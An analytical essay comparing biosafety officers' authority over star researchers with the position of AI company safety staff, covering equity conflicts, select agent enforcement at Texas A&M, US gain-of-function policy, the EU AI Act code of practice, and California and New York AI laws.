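Biosafety officers disagree about what their expertise is. In *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Antony Schwartz, Andrea Vogel and Mary Brock argued that people see biosafety mainly as compliance, and that this contributes to a shortage of staff. They wanted to define it as the study of biological hazards, with evidence-based methods for assessing and reducing risk. They thought recognition as a science would bring research money and better training, and cited nursing as a precedent because it had moved from following set procedures to testing what helps patients.

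One of their examples is lentiviral vectors, virus particles that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. People generally assume that the cells take up all the particles within 72 hours, and relax their precautions afterwards. Nobody had an obvious reason to fund a study of whether this is true for every inserted gene. The three also wanted research on autoclaves, which sterilise waste with pressurised steam. Measuring how long different containers and liquids need could make sterilisation quicker without making it less safe.

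An officer with such measurements could offer a sceptical professor evidence as well as a rule. But an officer who does research also needs publications, funding and perhaps access to the laboratories they inspect. Turning biosafety into a science could therefore give officers some of the reasons researchers have to avoid offending their peers.

The proposal has had some official support. NIH (2024) led work on a federal plan for agencies that fund the life sciences to prioritize support for applied biosafety research.

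### What officers learn on the job

Gillum put more weight on tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to pass on. At the University of New Hampshire, he learned the plumbing of a laboratory that held anthrax and plague. When a steam pipe burst in the ceiling, he knew to shut off the steam quickly. When a drain clogged elsewhere in the building, he traced it to an autoclave in which someone had probably melted a plastic container. During a week-long power cut, he called grocery stores to find dry ice for the freezer.

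Gillum also had to learn university politics. As a graduate student, he took a class in which the biosafety officer explained that an officer with the authority to close a laboratory might not be able to do so in practice. The class discussed how universities often treated tenured professors more leniently, and how an officer could use the IBC so that a decision didn't seem to come from one person. Gillum wanted more formal training because a course can evidently teach some of what officers usually learn through experience.

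The magazine printed two replies in *Training More Biosafety Officers*. Fellows at Stanford and Harvard warned that courses shouldn't reduce the basics of biosafety to technical know-how, because officers also need to adapt to unexpected situations and to their own institution. A scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the profession to write down and certify the lessons of past accidents, so that nobody had to learn them from another accident. They thought this would also persuade researchers, who expect evidence, to take officers seriously.

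That last claim is plausible but untested, and at Eastern, the biosafety officers' knowledge of the science did little to win them cooperation. A certificate might persuade a professor to listen to an officer they have never met, but it is unlikely to replace regular visits.

By 2025 Gillum was asking for much more than training. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, he blamed officers' limited visibility, authority and influence for the failure to replace an ageing workforce. He proposed a national biosafety agency that would set standards for the profession and support training and certification. A former adviser to a congressional commission agreed in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (2026), and wanted researchers to see safety specialists as partners.

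### Careers in AI safety

AI safety staff don't have a settled profession like this. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers specialists' views on research priorities in AI reliability and security, gives a rough guide to backgrounds in the field. Most respondents were experts in machine learning or computer science. About half held academic posts, and over a quarter did research in industry. Their most common answer for experience in their main field was 5 to 10 years, compared with more than 15 among biosafety professionals. The survey covered the wider field, so company safety teams may differ.

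Safety researchers can publish much of what they do. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that papers on understanding how models work fell from 56% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while papers on attacking and defending models, controlling their abilities and analysing threats rose from 18% to 60%. Unlike an inspector who finds an unlabelled bottle, a tester who finds a new way round a model's safeguards may therefore get a paper out of it, if the employer allows publication.

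Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. That is more than four times the average pay in biosafety, although the OpenAI figure is for one senior post and the average covers a whole profession. The job included running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI would consider experience in risk analysis or safety governance as well as in large technical systems, so a compliance professional could have applied.

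The Edge Singapore reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had chosen Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic. He had spent less than a year at Anthropic. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificial training data for its Gemini models, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*.

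People also move from safety work to making models more capable. Lilian Weng was OpenAI's head of safety systems and its vice-president of research and safety before she left in November 2024, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). She co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that she was returning to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

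These moves spread knowledge of how models are built, which testers need. They also mean that a tester may later want a job from the research leader whose model they are testing. Top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power and influence over what a company builds, and research leaders can offer both. Gillum, by contrast, stayed in biosafety for three decades, so he never had to worry about whether a professor he had annoyed would hire him as a virologist.

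### Whether peers understand the work and get a hearing

The case for peers is that they understand what they are reviewing and that other researchers listen to them. There is some support for the first claim in biosafety. While Gillum was managing a review committee, a researcher left part of a plague project off the forms, and the committee discovered the missing work only by asking questions. A former FBI agent who replied to Gillum's 2025 article recalled that the earliest warnings of misuse had come from scientists, such as a graduate student who noticed an unexpected pattern.

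But a scientist may know an organism well and still miss a danger. Gillum describes researchers who remove a gene from the bacterium *E. coli*, then put it back to confirm what it does. Sometimes the bacterium grows extra filaments, a change that can make it more harmful. A junior scientist might see this and not realise it matters. Even Gary Splitter, a former committee member at Wisconsin, said he had overlooked one effect of a gene in his own laboratory's bacteria.

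In AI, a research peer may also lack the expertise to judge some risks. A machine-learning researcher is a peer of the people who train a model, but may be unable to tell whether its advice on growing a pathogen would work. The company needs a biologist to judge that, and the model's developers may find a biologist easier to dismiss than another machine-learning researcher.

The claim that researchers listen to peers is also only partly right. Some professors objected to inspectors because of who they were, as Basbug's coordinators found. But researchers cooperated with Eastern's radiation staff, who were not their scientific peers, while Zach Adelman, a professor, had confrontations with senior colleagues at Virginia Tech. A peer probably starts with an advantage, particularly in a technical argument, but can lose it by asking for a delay that would set back the research.

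### Whether compliance professionals are more independent

The case for compliance professionals rests on their separate careers, their codes of practice and their smaller stake in the result.

A biosafety officer doesn't need a professor's vote for tenure or a place on the professor's next paper. Officers are also in short supply. Schwartz and colleagues opened their article with a joke about an officer who asks another to suggest candidates for a vacancy and learns that the other has three to fill. The shortage may protect officers from a star's complaint, because they can easily find another job and the university would have trouble replacing them.

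An officer with a separate career still depends on the employer. Gillum writes that some officers won't share what they know even with others in the profession, because they fear looking incompetent or losing their jobs after bad publicity. An officer with that fear might stand up to a professor but give way to a vice president.

Codes of practice address these pressures. ABSA International expects members to avoid conflicts of interest, work only within their competence and provide information about risks to employees and the environment. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations' *Code of Conduct* (2019) requires members to put safety above self-interest and avoid relationships that impair their independence. An officer can cite such a duty when refusing a colleague, which makes the refusal less personal.

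ABSA's ethics statement may not give much protection. It sets no penalty for violations, whereas ABSA's harassment rules allow it to expel a member. Officers can also work without joining ABSA. The statement also asks members to keep their services confidential, which could make it harder to warn outsiders about a hazard an employer wanted to hide. AI safety staff could adopt a similar code without waiting for a law, but it would need a rule for when confidentiality and safety conflict.

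Research peers may be too willing to approve a friend's experiment. Compliance professionals have less to gain from its success, but they aren't neutral either, because people may blame them for an accident and will rarely thank them for a discovery. Gillum and Vogel point out that an officer's success consists of accidents that didn't happen, which are hard to measure or reward. They also describe a conflict between following strict rules and using expert judgment. If outside reviewers may later apply a stricter standard, the officer has a reason to choose rigid controls even when they don't reduce the danger, and may become too willing to restrict harmless experiments.

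### Who refuses more often

This evidence doesn't make clear whether peers refuse colleagues more or less often than compliance professionals do. Peers have reasons to be lenient, because they exchange favours and review one another's work. But they may be tougher on technical points, because they can tell when a colleague is exaggerating the burden of a precaution. Some are also rivals who would be glad to see an experiment delayed.

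Committee records can't settle the question, since officers and professors usually review the same proposals together. A fair test would give both groups identical proposals, some with hidden faults, and vary the supposed researcher's name and funding. It would also have to count mistaken refusals as well as missed dangers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If NIH's draft policy lets single committee members approve lower-risk work, outsiders might be able to compare real decisions by officers and professors, provided the minutes identify who made each one.

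### What equity does to judgment

Many AI safety staff own equity in the company whose models they judge, whereas a professor on an IBC may want the university to prosper but doesn't own shares in it.

Suppose a tester holds $2 million in shares, and releasing a model would raise their value by 5%, to $2.1 million, unless the model causes a disaster that makes them worthless. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the shares would be worth $2.1 million × (1 − *p*) on average after a release, which is more than $2 million whenever *p* is below about 4.8%. A tester who thought only about money would approve a release with a 4% chance of disaster, but the people who might be harmed would surely reject it.

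Few testers think only about money, and shares also give them a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company. A delay doesn't always lower the share price, as Anthropic's rise in November showed. The more likely danger is that testers who own shares find reassuring evidence slightly more convincing than they otherwise would. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits who came more for the money than the mission.

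The timing of the shares also matters, because someone who expects a large batch in two months has a reason to avoid a quarrel until then. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over safety in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead people to skip oversight steps.

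Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, so he had some financial interest. His case shows that a person can give up shares to speak freely, but it isn't much evidence about those who stayed. Some may disagree with him, and others may be waiting for their shares. Mrinank Sharma's departure is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't say what had happened, according to CNN (2026).

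Shares that an employee already owns and can sell may have the opposite effect, because a rich tester can afford to lose the job. A company that wanted independent judgment from its testers could pay them more in cash and less in stock. Fortune (2026) reports that large AI companies already offer top researchers cash packages in the high six and seven figures. A company could also let testers keep unvested shares if it dismissed them after a safety dispute. Neither change would stop a tester from wanting colleagues' approval.

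### Combining the two

An institution could have research peers assess the danger and give a separate office the power to check their assessment and stop the work. The peers would choose the tests and interpret the results. The office would check that they had run the tests on the right model or organism, that someone had answered every objection, and that the work stayed within the approved limits. If it didn't, the office could halt the work without having to win a scientific argument.

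This would have suited the laboratory at Texas Tech. The principal investigators knew enough chemistry to limit batch sizes, but nobody outside the laboratory checked them. An inspector who knew little about explosives, but had a written limit and access to the records, might have discovered that students were making larger batches.

Arizona State's arrangement is fairly close to this design, since its committee judges experiments and its biosafety officer can suspend them in an emergency. OpenAI's training guidelines also split the work, but everyone involved is an employee and probably owns company shares. A separate verification office would need staff who were paid in cash rather than shares, had no prospect of joining the team they checked, and could report to the board.

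The office would still miss dangers that broke no condition, such as the unexpected filaments on *E. coli*. It would need the right to send work back to the peers, and enough scientific knowledge to recognise when to do so. Officers with doctorates are well suited to this. Both groups could also become careless if each relied on the other to catch mistakes, so each would need its own written list of what to check.

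Small institutions may not be able to afford both compliance professionals and research peers. A biosafety officer who works alone can't easily verify an assessment they helped to write. A university in that position could send protocols to scientists elsewhere for review, as Adelman did, and leave its own officer free to inspect the work and stop it.

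## Legal backing from outside the institution

A biosafety officer who asks a star researcher to stop an experiment usually has to rely on personal standing or a dean's support. An outside regulator can strengthen the officer's position. If the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can suspend every laboratory on campus that handles dangerous pathogens, the officer can tell the researcher that her colleagues' work is at risk too. The officer can also tell the dean that the university may lose several other stars by indulging one.

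The PI from the earlier example brings in $4.65 million a year. Suppose the university's other regulated laboratories bring in $100 million. If enforcing a rule against her creates a 10% chance that she leaves, the expected loss is $465,000 a year. If ignoring her violation creates even a 0.5% chance that a regulator stops the other work for a year, the expected loss is $500,000. A fairly remote threat can therefore outweigh a star's leverage, as long as the dean believes in it. If the dean puts the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss from ignoring the violation falls to $100,000, and the star's leverage is greater.

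Outside backing takes several forms. A sponsor can set conditions on its funding and withdraw the money if an institution breaks them, though the work remains legal. A legal duty applies no matter who pays for the work. Inspections give a regulator some chance of finding violations that nobody has reported, and protecting people who report violations makes reports more likely.

### Funding conditions and the select agent rules

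Following the NIH Guidelines is a condition of funding. If an institution breaks them, NIH can cut off grants across the campus. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval in advance for any or all recombinant projects, which would slow down many scientists who had done nothing wrong. Anyone may report a violation to NIH and the institution, but the institution then handles it, usually through its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), and reports back. NIH doesn't routinely audit these committees, so an officer who invokes NIH is mostly warning of what would happen if somebody complained.

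The select agent rules are federal law and apply to private companies as well as to universities with grants. They cover pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Recombinant work with a select agent must satisfy both sets of rules, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

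An institution must register before it can possess a select agent, and to register, it must name a Responsible Official, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The government approves this person after a security check. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires the official to have "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity" and to ensure that the institution complies. The official must be physically present at the site, have each registered room inspected every year, and see that the laboratory corrects and documents any deficiency.

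Under the NIH Guidelines, a biosafety officer's job is to inspect, advise and report. The responsible official in the Federal Select Agent Program has a stronger role. The program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* says the institution must delegate enough authority for the official to manage security, containment and emergencies. That includes direct input into changes to operations, staff and buildings, and a position senior enough that laboratory workers recognise the official's authority. The official should also be able to make or influence budget decisions. Oversight committees may help the official but shouldn't limit the official's authority.

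These provisions address several weaknesses of the ordinary biosafety officer's position. But the institution still employs the Responsible Official, and the manual describes no safeguard against a vice president making the job unpleasant.

The government may suspend an institution's registration if the institution doesn't meet the requirements, or if the government finds suspension necessary to protect public health and safety. The institution must then immediately stop all use of the agents covered by the order and secure them, according to the enforcement rule on FindLaw, so a dean can't exempt a researcher to persuade them to stay.

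### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University fell ill after contact with *Brucella*, the bacteria that Gary Splitter studied at Wisconsin. Two months later, three others tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Federal law required the university to report both incidents to the CDC immediately, but it didn't (Dallas Morning News, 2007).

The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year after confirming it, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project, the same small group that had asked biosafety committees for their minutes, obtained documents about both episodes. A university official said that its health policy at the time hadn't required it to report mere exposure to Q fever. But federal rules set a limit of seven days, according to Campus Safety Magazine's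 *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*, and a university's policy can't override federal rules.

On 20 April 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop work with *Brucella*, and on 30 June it extended the order to all select agents and toxins. A spokesman told CIDRAP News that the agency had never issued such a broad order to a laboratory. Inspectors spent five days on site in July. Their 21-page report found, among other problems, that researchers had studied *Brucella* and the Q fever bacterium without the CDC's prior approval, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The suspension was to last until the university corrected the problems, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

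Fines for breaking the select agent rules had usually been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and in September 2007 Texas A&M proposed to pay $10,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. In February 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine the health department's inspector general had imposed for such violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). Elsa Murano, who had been president for about six weeks, said she had proposed that sum so that the university could resume its biodefence work sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

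The suspension evidently worried the university more than the fine did. By February it had lasted more than seven months, and the university had an $18 million federal grant for research on bioterrorism agents. A president who offers a hundred times the original fine to reopen laboratories will probably listen to a safety officer who warns of another closure. Other universities could draw the same lesson. Texas A&M's suspension was still in force when the CDC inspected Splitter's laboratory, so Wisconsin's administrators had a recent example when they closed the laboratory.

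The case is weaker evidence that legal duties make people report, because Texas A&M already had those duties in 2006 and kept quiet for a year. The published accounts don't mention anyone overruling a safety officer or protecting a star researcher, so the failure may have been ignorance, disorganisation or a decision to hide bad news. The story also became public only because of an outside campaigner.

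An officer's legal backing also depends on which agents are on the government's select agent list. In January 2025 the government removed three species of *Brucella*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They had been among the agents laboratories most often registered. An officer who now finds a careless experiment with one of these species can't threaten a select agent suspension, although the bacteria are as infectious as before. The NIH Guidelines still apply if the work involves recombinant DNA.

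### City permits in Boston and Cambridge

A few American cities regulate laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, was the first. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA, the city council imposed a moratorium and asked a board of residents to study the risks. A 1977 ordinance then made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city doing recombinant work, including companies that take no federal money. Laboratories need a city permit, and Cambridge doesn't allow recombinant work at biosafety level 4.

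Boston tightened its rules after three laboratory workers at Boston University caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in 2004. The university was slow to recognise and report the infections. Under regulations from 2006, the Boston Public Health Commission issues permits for recombinant work and for laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Boston University's level 4 laboratory also needed the commission's approval before beginning research with the most dangerous pathogens.

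A city permit gives a biosafety officer another outside body to cite, and that body's staff can easily visit the laboratory. City officials' promotions don't depend on a professor's vote, but the officials may still want the jobs and taxes that laboratories bring. A city health department may also know less about a virus than the scientist who wants to study it.

City approval doesn't end disputes, either. In 2022 Boston University scientists made a hybrid Covid-19 virus by adding the spike protein of the Omicron variant to an earlier strain. The university's committee and the city commission had both approved the work. After it became public, NIH officials asked why the university hadn't consulted them first. The university said it didn't have to, because NIH hadn't directly funded the experiment. As a federal funder, NIH had only its funding conditions to rely on, and it learned about the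 research after the city had reviewed it.

### US policy since the May 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on dangerous biological research, a day before an earlier policy for overseeing such work was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026.

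The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and could, for example, make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An independent federal body must review research that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it.

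The policy gives institutions strong reasons to take their own reviewers seriously. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the PI must halt it immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Both the PI and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years over a failure to recognise and report such work. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. The federal reviewers may audit up to a quarter of PIs' declarations that their proposals are not covered by the policy.

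Grant agreements must also make compliance with the policy "material" to the government's decision to pay, so the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, can apply to false statements about compliance. The Act lets a private person who knows of a false statement sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and it bars employers from retaliating against employees who do so. A technician who knew that a PI had signed a false declaration would then have a financial reason to report it as well as a moral one.

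The policy was not yet fully in force in early December 2026. Institutions had until 16 January 2027 to create their review bodies and name a contact person, and federally funded work that might be covered was to stay suspended until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the reviews. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. This matters to a biosafety officer because a star researcher can dispute what counts as a "substantial risk" much more easily than whether a bacterium is on a list. The policy also can't ban privately funded research, because that would take an act of Congress. A new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal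 grantees. What about everyone else?*.

NIH's draft replacement for its Guidelines would strengthen the funding threat too. NIH could restrict or withdraw its approval of an institution's assurance of compliance, and research covered by the new policy could not go ahead without that approval. Withdrawal would be nearly equivalent to a select agent suspension, and would affect many more laboratories. NIH accepted comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

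### What European law asks of AI companies

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

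That chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk. It recommends that a board committee or another independent body oversee the work, and that the executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, would support and monitor them, but must not also be in charge of research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, would check whether the whole system is adequate.

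The code's preferred arrangement addresses a problem at several companies by separating the executive who monitors risk from research. A chief scientist such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan or Google DeepMind's Shane Legg could not be the only executive in that role. But the chapter lets companies adapt the arrangement to their own risks, so a company could argue for a different one.

The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. When OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for chips, it could cite only a public promise. Under the code, a similar team could at least argue that the company was not meeting a commitment to its regulator. The code asks companies to give risk staff enough independence to judge without bias, and not to punish workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

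The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A safety team can use the threat of such a fine, or of losing the European market, to make its case regardless of its standing with the chief executive.

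The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that sells one model in Europe still has duties concerning that model, but it's much less clear how far the Commission can investigate an experiment with a model the company never releases. OpenAI's break-in in July and its halt in September both happened during research or testing.

### Protection for AI employees in California and New York

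California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

The Act gives its main employment protection to people whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious incidents. An employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.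 If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least quarterly. OpenAI's framework gives its advisory group no right to take a disagreement to the board, but any member who qualifies for protection could now do so through this channel.

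The Act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so it might not have protected Tomek Korbak's communication with METR even if he had been warning of a danger. The Act also does not cover an ordinary engineer who happens to notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower law may help.

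New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects current and former employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

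Biosafety staff have comparable protection under a federal statute on contractors and grantees, which bars an employer with federal money from punishing an employee for reporting a substantial danger to public health related to the grant. The select agent rules also require the Responsible Official to give people the number of a government hotline that takes anonymous reports, though in a laboratory of six people the PI may easily guess who called.

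### No personal power to halt

None of these rules explicitly gives a safety officer a personal right to stop the work. The Responsible Official comes closest, because someone with authority to act for the institution can presumably order a halt. The Federal Select Agent Program's list of the official's duties runs from annual drills to limiting access to approved people, but it doesn't include a right to stop an experiment over the PI's objection. Under the July 2026 policy, the duty to halt falls on the PI, who has the most to lose from a halt.

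The AI laws don't include such a power either. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but the code doesn't give a company's risk officer a veto over a launch. California's attorney general can seek a penalty after a violation, and an employee can report one. Neither does much to stop an imminent release if the chief executive has decided to go ahead. Protection from retaliation makes it safer for employees to object, but the company doesn't have to act on their objections.

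Legislators may have good reasons for this. An officer with a legal veto could do a lot of damage by mistake, and courts would have to decide when someone had misused it. But a law could at least require institutions to name a person who may order a temporary halt, and leave the decision on restarting to others. Arizona State's rule for biosafety officers already works this way, though no law requires it.

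### Whether the threat works

The mechanism fails if nobody expects the regulator to act. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections of 230 registered institutions, but suspended or revoked no registrations. Two institutions were following corrective plans, and the programme referred one for possible penalties. The programme attributes this record to laboratories generally complying, and none of the 273 releases they reported caused illness or death. The threat of suspension may also deter violations well enough that the programme rarely has to carry it out. Still, a sceptical professor could conclude from the same figures that the officer is bluffing.

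Regular inspections make it harder to dismiss a safety officer's warning of legal consequences as a bluff. California's AI law has no comparable inspections, and its maximum penalty is less than OpenAI's reported average stock pay per employee in 2025. The law may influence a company more through publicity and lawsuits than through fines. Europe's penalties are large enough to matter to the richest companies, but regulators have been able to impose them only since August.

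Outside rules can also encourage paperwork at the expense of judgment. Select agent laboratories reported nine losses of material in 2024. One laboratory recovered the material, and the other eight cases turned out to be record-keeping problems. Accurate inventories are important for material such as anthrax, but reconciling records takes time that an officer could spend watching people work. If a state can penalise an AI company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will also prefer a framework that commits it to little. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law, and wrote a separate document for its legal obligations. The separation may just be for clarity, but it could also make the extra practices harder for a regulator to enforce.

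The most serious objection is that heavy penalties encourage people to hide accidents. Suppose reporting an infection carries a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost the university $5 million, an expected cost of $1 million. If hiding the infection would cost $10 million on discovery, but the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected cost of hiding it is $500,000. A university that cared only about money would hide it, even though being caught would cost twice as much as a suspension. An officer who discovered the infection would then face pressure from the whole institution, not just from one PI.

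Texas A&M stayed silent when the usual fines were small, so its case doesn't show that heavy penalties cause concealment. Reporting may have improved since the CDC made an example of it. In mid-2007, federal officials knew of only 15 exposures to select agents since the start of 2006, among about 350 authorised facilities. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the releases include many events too minor to count as exposures, but laboratories clearly now report many incidents that hurt nobody.

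A regulator can reduce the incentive to hide accidents by punishing a failure to report much more heavily than the accident itself. NIH's draft policy partly takes this approach. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use those reports in enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. An officer could then tell a worried PI that reporting a near miss wouldn't endanger the laboratory's grants. That assurance wouldn't cover an infection, which is the kind of incident Texas A&M failed to report.

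## How far the comparison holds

Most of the evidence that safety staff struggle to restrain star researchers comes from universities. Whether it also applies to AI companies depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Institutions enforce rules weakly against people they depend on.
2. AI companies depend on their leaders and star researchers in this way.
3. AI safety staff answer to those same people.
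4. Safety authority inside an AI company will therefore fail when using it costs the most.

The argument can hold even if safety staff win most of their disputes. A team that gets its extra tests and delays a few minor products may still lose the one dispute over a model the company badly needs.

### Objections and replies

Some companies are strict with people they can't do without. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses why an AI company might fail to pause when it should. One reader replied that firms designing computer chips and self-driving cars often have a fault-finding team bigger than the design team, and reward it for finding important faults. Another described quality engineers in regulated factories, who can veto any change. These firms presumably need their designers as much as a university needs its star professors,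 so dependence alone doesn't make enforcement weak.

But a serious flaw can cost a chip maker billions of dollars, so its managers want someone to find it first. If a pathogen escapes, or a model helps someone make one, most of the victims may be outside the lab or company. The quality engineers also have government rules to support them, and a third reader predicted that any company with highly developed risk management would turn out to answer to a regulator. It is more convincing to claim only that institutions go easy on people they depend on when outsiders would bear most of the harm.

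AI companies may also depend on individual researchers less than they think. In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Google is still one of the leading developers, but a star's leverage comes from how much executives fear the loss, even if the company would recover. Google's costly deal to bring Shazeer back in 2024 kept him for only about two years. An executive who remembers that may not want to risk losing another star over a safety check.

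The claim that safety staff answer to the people they must restrain has a few exceptions, such as Anthropic's Trust and the safety committee of OpenAI's board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found board-level oversight of risk at only three of 12 companies, and chief executives generally kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. One of the three was Naver, a South Korean internet company, whose framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee.

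Naver's rule suggests that companies could choose to avoid this dependence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an internal team should report on the risks of using a new model inside the company, and that an independent board should make the final decision. Outside experts could sit on that board, but in one version of the proposal the company would appoint them, so its leaders might still be able to replace anyone who refused approval too often.

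The conclusion is too strong. A stop may be very costly when the danger is also very great, and leaders might accept a long delay for a large risk even if they would refuse a small delay for a small one. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026, though as far as outsiders know, their leaders agreed with those decisions.

Safety authority is likely to fail when a halt is worthwhile for society but not for the company. Suppose halting a training run would cost a company $500 million, and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $10 billion. The halt is worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but for the company only if it is above 5%. Between those two figures, a chief executive who considers only the company will overrule a safety team that is right to call for a halt.

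If the halt cost $1 billion, the range would run from 1% to 10%. A higher cost therefore widens the range of dangers over which the safety team is right but loses, though the chief executive would still agree to halt if the danger were big enough. This conclusion is weaker than the original one, and it assumes that the chief executive and the safety team agree on the chance of disaster, which they probably wouldn't in a real dispute.

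### Supporters of the comparison

For several years, writers on AI policy have borrowed from biosafety, mostly its rules, but they have said much less about whether powerful scientists obey those rules.

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels, so that more dangerous models require stricter precautions. In *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, the blogger Vaniver pointed out that the people who wrote the biosafety levels could list the pathogens that belonged in each, whereas the AI levels had to be speculative. *Biosafety regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* notes that the US biosafety manual includes risk assessments of particular known agents. A biosafety officer can show a sceptical professor the entry for a bacterium, while an AI tester has to argue that a new model belongs at a higher level, perhaps against the researchers who know it best. A reader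 with experience of level 3 laboratories told Vaniver that the metaphor was good but that the company's commitments were still only voluntary.

The LessWrong essay considered nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and hospitals as models for AI companies, then suggested that gain-of-function laboratories might be a better comparison. It cited someone who had worked in a biological laboratory and said that workers generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, while leaders tried to have the laboratory placed in the lowest safety category. This is one person's recollection, told second-hand, but an AI company has a similar incentive when it decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

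Familiarity with danger may make people careless in both settings. One reader of the essay wrote that his wife's colleagues in a level 3 laboratory put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. He thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened yet. Megan Palmer, a Stanford researcher, warned that scientists who govern themselves without outside checks could develop a "culture of invincibility over time" (Medical Xpress, 2015).

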